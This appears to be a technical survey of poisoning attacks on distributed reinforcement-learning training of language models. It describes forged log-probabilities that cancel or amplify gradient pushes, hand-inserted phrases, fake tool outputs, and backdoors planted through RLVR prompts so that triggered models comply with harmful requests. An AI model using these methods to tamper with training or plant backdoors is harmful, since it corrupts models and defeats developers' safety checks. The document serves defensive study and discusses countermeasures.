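A worker needs to misreport a probability only slightly to trigger the clip. For this token, reporting a probability below 0.167 removes a positive push, and reporting one above 0.25 removes a negative push. Because no probability can exceed 1, a worker cannot shield a token from a negative push if the policy already gives it a probability above 0.8. It also cannot raise the weight of a positive token above 1.2.

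Shielding would help an attacker who lacks the answer key. If the attacker submits a wrong answer, reporting false log-probabilities for the tokens of an inserted phrase could keep the update from training the policy away from that phrase.

Amplified punishment is more dangerous because ordinary clipping sets no upper limit on it. An attacker that wants the policy to stop writing 2 + 2 = 4 could submit a rollout that contains the correct equation but fails for another reason, and report a probability of 0.01 for a "4" that the policy gives 0.9. The ratio is then 90, so this token counts as much as 90 honest ones with the same advantage. INTELLECT-2 shrank any update whose gradient norm exceeded 0.1, but this limits only the update's size, so a single token with a weight of 90 could still outweigh honest rollouts in setting its direction.

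### Truncation, masking and two-sided clipping

Trainers often cap the correction ratio because ratios computed from honest log-probabilities can also be extreme. Truncation replaces a ratio above a cap C with C, while masking replaces it with zero. IcePop, a masking method, also discards ratios that are too small. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) gives verl's default cap as 2 and mentions 0.5 to 5 as a possible range for IcePop. Truncation has no lower limit beyond a numerical safety bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

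INTELLECT-2 limited the update ratio with a second threshold, δ = 4, for tokens with negative advantages:

smaller of min(ratio, δ) × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

Jaghouar and colleagues introduced it because ordinary clipping allowed ratios of a hundred or more on such tokens, and the resulting jumps in the loss made larger models collapse. The change made training much more stable. They did not intend it as a defense against false reports, and their trainer did not use reported log-probabilities.

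The table shows the weight each rule gives the example token's gradient at the first optimizer step when the reported probability is 0.02 (too low) or 0.5 (too high). An honest report would give a weight of 1.

| Rule | Positive, too low | Negative, too low | Positive, too high | Negative, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping with reported values | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two-sided clipping with reported values | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
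| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Masking above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recomputation, reports ignored | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under two-sided clipping, the expression for a negative token becomes constant above a ratio of 4, so the punishment disappears. If a network combined this rule with reported log-probabilities, a worker could amplify a punishment up to fourfold with a low report, or cancel it with an even lower one. Truncation keeps the gradient at the cap, so any low enough report doubles the weight of a positive token. A worker can also exploit masking, but only with a report that keeps the ratio inside the accepted range. With a range of 0.5 to 5, reporting a probability of 0.05 for the token in the example gives a ratio of 4 and quadruples its weight.

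All these rules treat each token separately, but a trainer can instead compute one ratio for the whole response by multiplying the token ratios. Small errors then compound. In Li's example, an average token ratio of 1.1 yields a product of 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. A worker that misreported every token's probability by 1% in the same direction would change the product for a 1,000-token response by a factor of about 21,000.

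Taking the geometric mean removes this dependence on length. Li suggests rejecting responses whose mean ratio falls outside 0.999 to 1.001. This range is so narrow that misreporting one token's probability by a factor of ten gets a 1,000-token response rejected, because it shifts the mean by 0.23%. A worker could therefore get its own rollout rejected. This is much like withholding it, except that the rollout may still count toward the group's mean reward.

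According to Templar Research, the trainer in grail uses a length-normalized ratio for each response and gives every token in it the same weight. If the trainer relies on log-probabilities reported by workers, a worker could falsify them to change the weight of a whole response, but not of a single phrase within it.

### Text that the policy never sampled

An attacker's most useful lie is about where the text came from. Suppose a worker inserts a four-token phrase by hand, and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.01. The phrase then has a probability of 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸, under the policy. Because the worker inserts the phrase every time, its behavior probability is 1, and the correct importance ratio is 10⁻⁸.

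A weight this small nearly removes the rollout from training, as intended. The correction makes the average update match the one the trainer would get by sampling from the policy itself, and the policy would write this phrase there only once in 100 million attempts. Using a separate ratio for each token protects less, because each token of the phrase keeps 1% of its weight.

If the worker instead claims that the policy sampled the phrase, it reports a probability of 10⁻⁸. The ratio becomes 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁸ = 1, and training reinforces the phrase at full weight, as it would if the policy had actually sampled this unlikely phrase.

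If the trainer recomputes the log-probabilities, the ratio is again 1, and the worker doesn't need to report a false value. The trainer's own policy assigns the phrase a probability of 10⁻⁸, which becomes the denominator. Recomputation therefore prevents a worker from misreporting a sampled token's log-probability, but the trainer still treats inserted text as sampled text.

Checking the report against the policy doesn't help either, because the check would reject a worker that truthfully reported a probability of 1 and accept one that falsely claimed to have sampled the phrase. Like INTELLECT-2's activation fingerprints, the check cannot show that the policy generated the text, so a network still needs a plausibility test or assigned random numbers.

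Clipping can slow the rise in the phrase's probability when the trainer takes several optimizer steps per batch. Once some poisoned rollouts have raised a token's probability by 20%, the remaining ones in that batch no longer push it up. If each batch raised the probability by exactly 20%, a token would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, but a single large step can overshoot the limit.

With only one step per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping never takes effect, as Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*. Blagoev and colleagues used this setting, so clipping could not have slowed their attacks.

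### How closely a validator can check

In grail, the log-probabilities a miner reports must match those of the correct version of the model. Templar Research does not publish the tolerance, but some tolerance is necessary because inference and training software round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

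Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured it on about 12 million tokens for each of two models. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. They expressed the difference in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because its typical size in that form hardly depends on how confident the model is. If the two programs differ by d in log-odds, the ratio of their probabilities is

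p + (1 − p) · e^d

where p is the training software's probability. The same d therefore changes the ratio a lot for an uncertain token and very little for a confident one.

For the dense model, 99% of the differences were below 0.34 in either direction and the largest was 2.13. For the mixture-of-experts model, the corresponding figures were 1.06 and 19.38. Small rounding errors can change which subnetworks the mixture-of-experts model uses, and the two programs selected different ones in an average of 3.7 of its 24 layers.

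The table converts the 99% limits into the range of reports that a validator would have to accept from honest workers.

| Probability in the trainer's software | Honest reports, dense model | Honest reports, mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.98 |

For the token at 0.2, clipping removes a positive push when the reported probability is below 0.167 and a negative push when it is above 0.25. Both ranges in the first row extend past these thresholds, so a worker could block either push with a report that looks like ordinary rounding. The check is more effective against large lies. On the mixture-of-experts model, it would stop a worker from amplifying a negative push on this token beyond about 2.5 times its normal strength, and it would easily catch a report of 0.01 for a token at 0.9.

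The table also suggests setting the tolerance in log-odds. A fixed tolerance on log-probabilities that is loose enough for uncertain tokens is looser than necessary for confident ones, so a worker could misreport those by more. Either kind of tolerance must allow some outliers, because about 100 tokens in an honest 10,000-token response will fall outside a 99% limit. An attacker could hide a few values with larger falsifications among those outliers.

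Pooling many tokens may reveal a pattern that can't be seen in any single token. An honest worker's software computes the log-probabilities before the answer is scored, so its rounding errors should not depend on whether the advantage is positive or negative. An attacker's false values would depend on the advantage's sign if the attacker wanted to protect some tokens and suppress others.

A tolerance that works early in training may be too tight later. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose mismatch rose sharply at about step 300, when its accuracy collapsed. A validator with a fixed tolerance would probably have started rejecting honest workers at that point. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch down, which suggests that its growth depends on how training changes the weights as well as on limited numerical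 precision.

Templar Research added a second check because miners can alter the tokens and still report every number correctly. Some miners on the live network altered the first few tokens of a response to insert a shortcut or leak the answer. Validators look at the probabilities the model gives to all the submitted tokens, mainly the 10th percentile. They also examine the opening of the response separately, because a few altered tokens hardly move the 10th percentile of a long response but have a larger effect in a short window. The test sometimes flags honest rollouts, so validators penalize a miner only when a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail.

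### The cost of ignoring reports

Ignoring the workers' log-probabilities would prevent false ones from affecting training, but training may need them even when the workers are honest. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares both of verl's designs with VeXact, a system in which generation and training produce identical probabilities. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO kept a reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. When the trainer recomputed the log-probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the trainer accepted the log-probabilities from the generating software, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse.

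So neither design is safe, even when everyone is honest. Recomputation puts the wrong probability in the denominator, because the trainer's software did not generate the text. Accepting the reported value fixes the denominator, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's software. An update that helps there may not help in the software that generates the next rollouts. In a separate short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage.

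The most effective repair came close to VeXact's results by truncating the correction ratio for each token and rejecting responses with too much total mismatch. Both steps need the log-probabilities from the machine that generated the text, which a hostile worker in an open network can falsify.

Making the calculations match exactly would resolve the conflict, because the trainer could then compute the worker's log-probabilities itself and reject any report that differed. VeXact does this by using the same model code for generation and training and by fixing the order of operations, though this reduces speed somewhat. An open network would have to make the calculations match across its contributors' different machines.

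Other evidence suggests that training can sometimes work without importance weights. Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic puzzles for 300 steps, with two updates per batch. Training changed little when they stopped using the ratio as a weight but kept the clip, and it became unstable when they removed the clip. But the rollouts were fresh and the runs were much shorter than the one that collapsed at step 1,665, so the result may not extend to long runs on strangers' machines.

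They also propose LGPO, a method that needs no old log-probabilities. It skips responses that the current policy already finds very likely, with an average token probability above about 0.86, and gives the rest their normal weight. With one update per batch, LGPO stayed stable while GRPO collapsed, and it cut training time by about 18% compared with recomputing the old log-probabilities. Under LGPO, a worker has no log-probability to falsify, but the method doesn't protect against inserted text. An improbable phrase lowers a response's average token probability, so LGPO is less likely to skip that response.

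*Beyond Precision* offers another remedy that does not use the reports. Zhang, Li and colleagues noticed that the average response length tripled within a few steps, well before training collapsed. They used this surge to decide when to start halving the learning rate, which stabilized training of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In an open network, workers that deliberately submitted long answers might trigger the halving too early.

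### Poisoned off-policy evaluation

No published experiment appears to have tested forged log-probabilities in language-model training. The nearest evidence comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. For example, a hospital might use records of past treatments to judge a new treatment rule before trying it on patients. Several off-policy evaluation methods use the same importance ratios as the trainers described here.

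Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, attacked five such methods on simulated medical and control tasks. Their attacker slightly altered the recorded states, such as a patient's measurements, rather than reporting false probabilities. The evaluator estimated the behavior policy from these records, so its denominators were wrong.

They report that corrupting 3% to 5% of the states caused errors of more than 340% in an HIV task. That figure appears to come from a method that uses no importance ratios, so it is weak evidence about the effect of false log-probabilities. The results for pole balancing are more relevant. A method that multiplied the ratios at each step without normalizing them had an error of more than 4 billion percent, while two methods that divided by the sum of the weights had errors below 0.1%. But normalization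 did not always help. When the task was to drive a car up a hill, one normalized method had an error of 100% and the other had errors of 47% to 99%.

The evaluator kept estimated behavior probabilities at or above 0.01, which capped each step's ratio at 100. This did not stop the attack, because the ratios from ten steps at the cap multiply to 10²⁰. A language model's response can have thousands of steps, so a trainer that uses whole-response ratios also needs to cap the product.

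These experiments show that a small change to the data can ruin a calculation based on importance ratios, but not how often a forged report would succeed in GRPO, because they measured errors in an estimate rather than the behavior of a trained model. The attacker also knew exactly how the evaluator worked.

The advantage of normalization may not carry over either. The library verl can divide all the weights in a batch by their average after truncating them. If an attacker supplies a quarter of the tokens and gets each a weight of 2, while honest tokens have a weight of 1, the average is 1.25. Normalization reduces the weights to 1.6 and 0.8, but the attacker's share of the total weight is 40% both before and after. The truncation cap of 2 keeps that share from growing further.

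## What research on reward and environment poisoning established

Researchers were studying how to poison reinforcement learning well before open networks used it to train language models. They mostly attacked programs that played games or steered simulated robots. The theory describes such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step, the learner is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and the action. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action can be one token or a whole turn.

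The attacker picks a target policy, which specifies an action for every state, and looks for the smallest change to the learner's experience that makes this policy optimal. The difficulty depends on whether the attacker can change rewards, transitions or data that has already been collected.

### Changing the rewards

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, state the problem for an attacker who replaces the true reward function R with R′:

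minimize the size of R′ − R, subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

Here ρ is a policy's average reward per step under R′, and ε is the margin by which the attacker wants the target policy's ρ to exceed that of other policies. The number of other policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to make the target outperform those that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, this reduces the number of conditions from about 10³⁰ to 100.

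In an example with one state and two actions, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. An attacker who wants the learner to choose B by a margin of 0.1 must change the two rewards by 1.1 in total. The attacker can lower A's reward to 0.45 and raise B's to 0.55, changing each by 0.55, or leave B's reward alone and lower A's to −0.1.

Changing both rewards keeps each change small, but leaving B alone requires less total change over time because the attacker alters a reward only when the learner tries A. If the learner tries A 1,000 times in a million steps, the changes add up to 1,100, compared with 550,000 when the attacker changes both rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, for attacks like the one that leaves B alone, the average change per step shrinks toward zero against any learner whose total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps.

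They also prove that a reward attack is always possible, whatever the target policy, and they bound its cost. For each state s and each action a that the target policy avoids there, let

χ(s, a) = (ρ(target, but with a in s) − ρ(target) + ε) / μ(s)

or zero if this is negative. The averages use the true rewards, and μ(s) is the share of time the altered policy spends in s. The cheapest attack costs at most the size of χ and at least α/2 times its largest value, where α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two choices. In the two-action example, χ is 1.1 and α is 1, so the largest change must be between 0.55 and 1.1. The two attacks described above sit at the two ends of this range.

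*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. The learner keeps a table, Q, of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state, and multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. If g is the largest gap, across all states, between the true value of the best action and that of the action the attacker wants, the attack must fail when Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2 and can succeed when Δ is above (1 + γ)g/2.

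With γ = 0, both thresholds in the two-action example are 0.5, half the gap. With γ = 0.9, they are 0.05 and 0.95, which leaves a wide range between them undecided. In a five-state corridor that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132, and attacks worked at 0.1, which is below the upper threshold.

Watching the learner makes an attack much faster if the attacker can make large changes to rewards. An attacker that adapted to the learner's current table and changed rewards by up to 1 waited about 30 steps in total for the learner to follow the target policy. An attacker that ignored the table and changed rewards by up to 0.2 waited about 9,400 steps.

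These attackers knew the environment in advance, but *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learner and does nearly as well as one with full knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Zeng and Singh made several standard algorithms learn bad policies by changing the rewards at a small fraction of steps.

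The guarantee that any target is possible depends on the attacker being able to change each reward separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features, so changing one weight changes many rewards. For example, if an action's reward is w · x and three actions have x = 0, 0.5 and 1, no value of w makes the middle action the only best one.

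One study reduces the question of whether an attacker can impose a given policy, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, to an optimization problem that a computer can solve. The study tried this test on simplified versions of three simulated control tasks. Judged by the learners' final policies, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classed as robust.

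### Changing what happens next

An attacker who cannot change the rewards may still control where each action leads. The optimization problem has the same form, with the transition probabilities P in place of R. Rakhsha and colleagues show that this attack is harder and sometimes impossible. For instance, if every action in every state earns the same reward, changing the transitions cannot make one policy better than another.

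In the two-action example, A earns 1 more than B immediately, so the attacker has to make A lead to a state that is worse by more than 1. The general attack works in the same way. It leaves the target policy's transitions alone and diverts other actions toward a "sink", the state with the lowest long-run value. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this succeeds if the sink is bad enough to outweigh the other actions' advantages. They also prove that any successful transition attack costs at least

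δ · α · (largest χ) / (2 · largest |V|)

where V is the long-run value of a state under the target policy, χ is computed with no margin, and δ is the fraction of each original transition probability that the attacker must preserve. The bound is lower when some states are much better or worse than average, because diverting the learner then has a larger effect. In a simulation with four states, transition attacks became impossible once the required margin exceeded 0.85, while reward attacks always remained possible.

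Some attackers instead falsify what the learner observes. For a robot, moving an obstacle and faking a camera image are different attacks, but a language model's state is the text it has read, so changing an observation also changes the state.

### Editing a finished data set

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, consider an attacker who waits until the data are complete. The learner estimates rewards and transitions from a list of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker edits only the rewards and must

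minimize the size of r′ − r, subject to Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every s and every other a

In the simplest example, a learner moves between two states. In either state, it earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other. The data contain four records, one for each choice in each state. To make moving better by a margin of 1, the attacker swaps the rewards, changing all four by 1. The size of the overall change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is 2.

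Let D be the target policy's greatest disadvantage in Q plus the margin, n the smallest number of records for any choice, and T the total number of records. For this measure of cost, Ma and colleagues prove that the cheapest attack costs between

½(1 − γ) · D · √n and ½(1 + γ) · D · √T

With γ = 0.9, this gives a range of 0.1 to 3.8 for the example. Extra records of the same choice increase the total change needed, because the attacker has to shift their average. The changes can still be small compared with the original rewards. In a simulated vehicle task with 400 records, the original rewards had a total size of 113, and changes with a total size of 0.73 sent the vehicle to a different destination.

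### Why the bounds do not transfer to language models

Most of these theorems assume that the learner can visit every state many times, but a language model has far too many states for this. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and Ma and colleagues assume that every state-action pair appears in the data. The waiting time for Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack grows with the square of the number of states in a grid world, so the attack is fast on a small grid. But a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10^5176 different texts of 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound meaningless for a language model.

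Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy keeps returning to every state. They simulated attacks with four states and timed the calculations for 100 states. A language model almost never writes the same long text twice, so μ(s) is close to zero for nearly every text. Dividing the margin by μ(s) then makes the upper bound on the attacker's cost very large.

In practice, an attack on a language model can take much less poisoning than this suggests, because the model generalizes from poisoned texts to similar ones, as the honest models did with the false equation. Generalization might also protect some behaviors, as shared features do when rewards are linear, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that their guarantee may not hold in nonlinear environments.

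### Backdoors in games and robots

A backdoor attacker wants the network to take a target action only when a trigger is present. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors in neural networks that played Atari games. During training, the attacker stamped a small patch on some of the game screens as the trigger, then gave a reward of 1 if the network took the target action and −1 if it did not. The stronger attacker in the paper could also override the network's action, while the weaker one controlled only the screens and rewards from the environment.

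A later method, BadRL, places the trigger in the states where the target action would do the most damage. To find these states, the attacker trains a separate network on the victim's task. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) point out in *SleeperNets* that this requires full access to the task.

Fixed rewards of 1 and −1 can fail because they favor the target action by only 2. If another action leads to 5 more in future rewards, the learner will still prefer it. Rathbun and colleagues avoid this by waiting for the episode to end and editing the completed rollout before the learner trains on it. At a randomly chosen step, they insert the trigger and set the reward to

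(c if the learner took the target action, otherwise −c) − αγ · (value of the next state)

The attack estimates the value from later rewards in the same rollout, and α controls how much of that value it subtracts. If it subtracts the full value, only the target action matters at that step. The attack also adjusts the previous step's reward so that the edit does not change how the learner values ordinary states. A proof for an idealized version shows that the optimal policy always takes the target action when it sees the trigger and otherwise remains optimal for the original task.

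TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets are mainly of historical interest here, since they attacked small networks and all needed to change rewards. Two recent methods extend this work to safety rules and physical robots. The table compares all five methods, and the BadRL row gives Rathbun and colleagues' result for a variant with a handmade trigger.

| Method | Amount poisoned | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
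| TrojDRL (2019) | 0.025% of states | Six Atari games | Normal play without the trigger, poor play with it |
| BadRL variant | 5% of steps | Simulated highway merging | Attack success of 40% at most |
| SleeperNets (2024) | As little as 0.0006% of steps | Six simulated tasks, from driving to trading | 100% attack success on all six |
| PNAct (2025) | One episode in about 5 to 25 | Three simulated robots | Broke the safety limit in 41 of 45 setups |
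| DGBA (2026) | 5% of steps | A wheeled robot in a real room | 83.5% attack success |

Agents poisoned by SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of the normal return on every task. On highway merging, with a poisoning budget of 0.5%, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with 57% for a TrojDRL variant that could not override actions and less than 1% for a BadRL variant. Rathbun and colleagues weakened both older methods to give all three attackers similar access, so the originals might have done better.

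Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, attacked policies that had to reach a goal while limiting a separate cost for entering hazards. Their trigger was a particular arrangement of vases in the room. In one typical setup, where the cost limit was 25, the average cost rose from 23 to 46 when the vases were in that arrangement, and the reward rose too. All four failures occurred when the attackers poisoned only one episode in 20 or 25.

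Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested a robot that used both a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker could put a printed patch on the floor but could not alter the scanner's readings. Older methods did much worse than in simulation, with BadRL succeeding in 57.0% of trials, TrojDRL in 34.5% and SleeperNets in 21.3%. Huang and colleagues' method, DGBA, trains on many generated versions of the patch so that the backdoor responds to it under varied conditions. When DGBA used a single fixed patch instead, its success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%.

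PNAct replaces the policy's loss function, and DGBA adds its own updates toward the target action. A worker that can only submit rollouts can do neither, so these results are weak evidence about open networks. The robot's difficulties may not apply to language models either, since a model receives a trigger's exact tokens, while a camera sees a patch from changing angles and in changing light.

### When validators recompute the rewards

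If validators recompute every reward, a worker cannot use the reward attacks described above and can no longer impose an arbitrary policy. In the two-action example, if A is a right answer and B a wrong one, the gap between their rewards stays at 1.

The theory offers no such protection when both answers are correct. Suppose A and B are the same solution, except that B contains an unwanted phrase. Both earn a reward of 1, so the gap between them is zero, which makes Zhang and colleagues' threshold for a safe amount of poisoning zero as well. Even a small influence could then decide which version the policy prefers, and a worker can still exert that influence by selecting rollouts and inserting wording.

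Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with large gaps between the best actions and the rest. A judge model creates such a gap for wording when it gives 0 to solutions containing text it recognizes as unwanted.

Like the SleeperNets attacker, a worker in a rollout network can edit a completed rollout before the update. The worker cannot set the rewards, but it can write the actions, which SleeperNets does not change. The worker could therefore include the target behavior in right answers and omit it from deliberately wrong ones. Honest scoring would then produce roughly the same pattern of positive and negative feedback that TrojDRL created by changing rewards.

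### False outputs from a worker's tools

In a multi-turn task, a language model may call a search engine or run a program, read the output and continue. If the worker hosts these tools, it controls part of what the policy reads. Its position is similar to that of the weaker attacker in *TrojDRL*, who supplies a corrupted environment but cannot choose the actions. Rakhsha and colleagues named conversational agents as a natural target for transition attacks, because their state is the conversation history. These studies did not test language models with tools, so what follows is an inference from their results.

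Suppose the policy can solve a programming task with either of two libraries, A and B, and gets the right answer 80% of the time with each. The worker makes half of the calls to library A return a false error from which the policy never recovers, so rollouts that use A now succeed 40% of the time. If the worker supplies the whole group and the policy uses the libraries equally often, the mean reward is 0.6. The average advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, is −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B.

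Training therefore moves the policy toward B, even though every reward is correct. The false error has the same role as the sink in Rakhsha and colleagues' transition attack. As the policy learns to avoid A, the worker has fewer outputs to falsify.

The usual checks on the text would not detect this, because the policy really wrote its own turns in response to what it read. When a validator feeds the same false output through its copy of the model, the token ranks, log-probabilities and activation fingerprints all match.

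False outputs can also make unwanted content look natural. The token-rank check caught the unwanted library because nothing in the context called for importing it. A fake documentation page that recommends the library could make the import look justified enough to pass the check. But the policy might then learn to use the library only when a page recommends it, which would make the attack less useful.

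A false tool output may not affect the reward if the policy can solve the problem without the tool. Horizontal sharing also weakens the attack. If the worker supplies a quarter of each group and honest workers' tools behave normally, library A's overall success rate drops only from 80% to 70%, so the gap between the libraries is 10 percentage points instead of 40.

The danger is greater when the reward depends on the environment, such as when a program must pass tests or an agent must leave a database in the right state. If the worker runs the tests and the validator scores only the worker's record of them, the worker controls the reward again. In INTELLECT-2, workers ran the programs in their own responses, so the rewards for programming tasks were exposed to this attack unless someone else reran the tests.

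A validator can replay the recorded tool calls in a clean copy of the environment and compare the outputs. This works for programs that always return the same result, but a live search engine may return different results an hour later, so even an honest worker's outputs may not match. For such tools, the network could route every call through a trusted server and keep its own record of the outputs, so that workers generate only the policy's turns.

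## Planting backdoors in language models through reinforcement-learning data

A backdoor is harder to notice than an odd phrase repeated in every answer, because only the attacker knows what triggers it. The attackers who planted backdoors in game-playing networks had to change rewards. With a language model, an attacker can plant one by changing the prompts, without changing the scoring rule, and a worker who controls only the rollouts may partly succeed.

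### Poisoned preferences

Early attacks of this kind corrupted the human feedback used in training. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores, so anyone who supplies some of the comparisons can influence the reward.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks from 2024. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tampered with the comparisons so that the finished model would comply with harmful requests containing a secret word. The attack in *RLHFPoison* made the model's responses much longer when a trigger appeared.

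Poisoning human feedback is an inefficient way to plant a backdoor, because the poisoned comparisons have to change the reward model before its scores can change the policy. When Guo and colleagues compared training methods, this one produced the weakest backdoors, even though the attacker had to poison both the reward model and the policy's training data.

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that checks only the final answer. An attacker who writes the prompt can influence what the policy has to do to reach that answer.

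### How training ties a behavior to a trigger

A simple model shows what the training data must contain. Write the log-odds of the behavior, log(p / (1 − p)), as

log-odds = u + v · t

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. All prompts share u, but v matters only when the trigger is present. Suppose the behavior starts at log-odds of −7, a probability of about 0.1%, and each update that rewards it on a triggered prompt adds 0.1 to both u and v. After 50 updates, the policy shows the behavior on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on 12% of ordinary ones.

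Training on ordinary prompts can undo this leak. If the behavior lowers the reward on those prompts, the updates reduce u without changing v. After 100 triggered updates and enough ordinary ones to bring u back to −7, the behavior again appears on 95% of triggered prompts but on only 0.1% of the others.

Ordinary prompts that neither reward nor punish the behavior do not change u. The leak can still be small if the trigger has many features of its own, because each of them absorbs part of the change. With nine such features and one shared feature, the behavior would occur 95% of the time with the trigger and about 0.25% of the time without it.

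Attackers use this contrast deliberately. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in coding agents through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. It paired poisoned examples with clean copies that lacked the trigger, so that the model would react to the trigger and not to the surrounding text.

### Two hundred prompts and an untouched verifier

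Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor through GRPO without changing the scoring rule or writing any of the policy's training rollouts. Their prompts combine an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and steer the policy to stop before solving the problem if it refuses the request. A refusal therefore scores 0, while a response that complies and then solves the problem scores 1. If four of the eight rollouts in a group comply and succeed while four refuse, the compliant ones get an advantage of +1 and the refusals get −1. The update then favors harmful compliance even though the rule scored every answer correctly.

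In GRPO training, a model learns nothing from a prompt if all its rollouts earn the same reward, so the researchers first tried candidate prompts on other models and kept those with the most varied results. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the finished backdoor succeeded 59% of the time. The success rate fell to 43% without the preference for varied results, and to 9% without a check that the other models' responses were both harmful and correct.

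They added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, an average of about 2% of the data. The table averages their results over the three subjects. In each pair, the first number comes from training on clean data and the second from training on the poisoned mixture. A higher safety score is better.

| Model | Harmful responses with the trigger | Safety score without the trigger | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
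|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 13% → 74% | 32.8 → 32.5 | 46.3% → 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15% → 64% | 33.8 → 33.6 | 48.5% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 11% → 63% | 37.5 → 37.2 | 52.8% → 52.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 26% → 69% | 27.8 → 27.8 | 21.2% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11% → 75% | 23.0 → 22.7 | 34.7% → 34.9% |

On average, the share of harmful responses with the trigger rose from 15% to 69%. The paper's abstract describes a 73% loss of safety, more than these results support. The results in the last two columns would not alert a developer who tested the model without the trigger.

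The backdoor also carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than one planted by supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on 200 poisoned examples, a model produced harmful output in 39% of tests on such tasks, compared with 82% after reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model particular pairs of prompts and responses, while reinforcement learning amplifies whatever harmful behavior the model can already produce. Two backdoor-removal defenses cut the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate to 24% to 29%, but left the reinforcement-learning backdoor's rate at 57% to 61%.

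The attack's long trigger is a practical weakness, because a filter could spot a set of instructions more easily than a single word. The trigger also works slightly as a jailbreak on its own. Before the backdoor training, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmful compliance on JailbreakBench from 2% to 18%, so the training strengthened an existing tendency. The researchers say the method is impractical for tasks such as classification, and they tested it only as a general way around safety training.

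### What a worker with assigned prompts could do

This attacker supplies prompts and lets the policy write the responses. If the poisoned prompts were in the network's dataset, honest workers would carry out the attack. Their activation fingerprints, log-probabilities and token ranks would be correct, and even answers sampled with assigned random numbers would teach the backdoor. A network that takes problems from outsiders therefore has to check the problems as well as the rollouts.

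A worker in Gensyn's SAPO supplies both the questions and the responses, so it could write successful responses that comply and failed responses that refuse, without waiting for the policy to comply by chance. A receiver could block this by accepting only questions from a known dataset.

If the network assigns the prompts, as INTELLECT-2 does, the worker cannot add a trigger or a harmful request to them. The worker could choose a trigger that some assigned prompts already contain, such as a topic or a common word, then include the unwanted behavior in correct answers to those prompts and submit ordinary work for the rest. The false equation in the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues resembled this attack, since it applied to only some problems.

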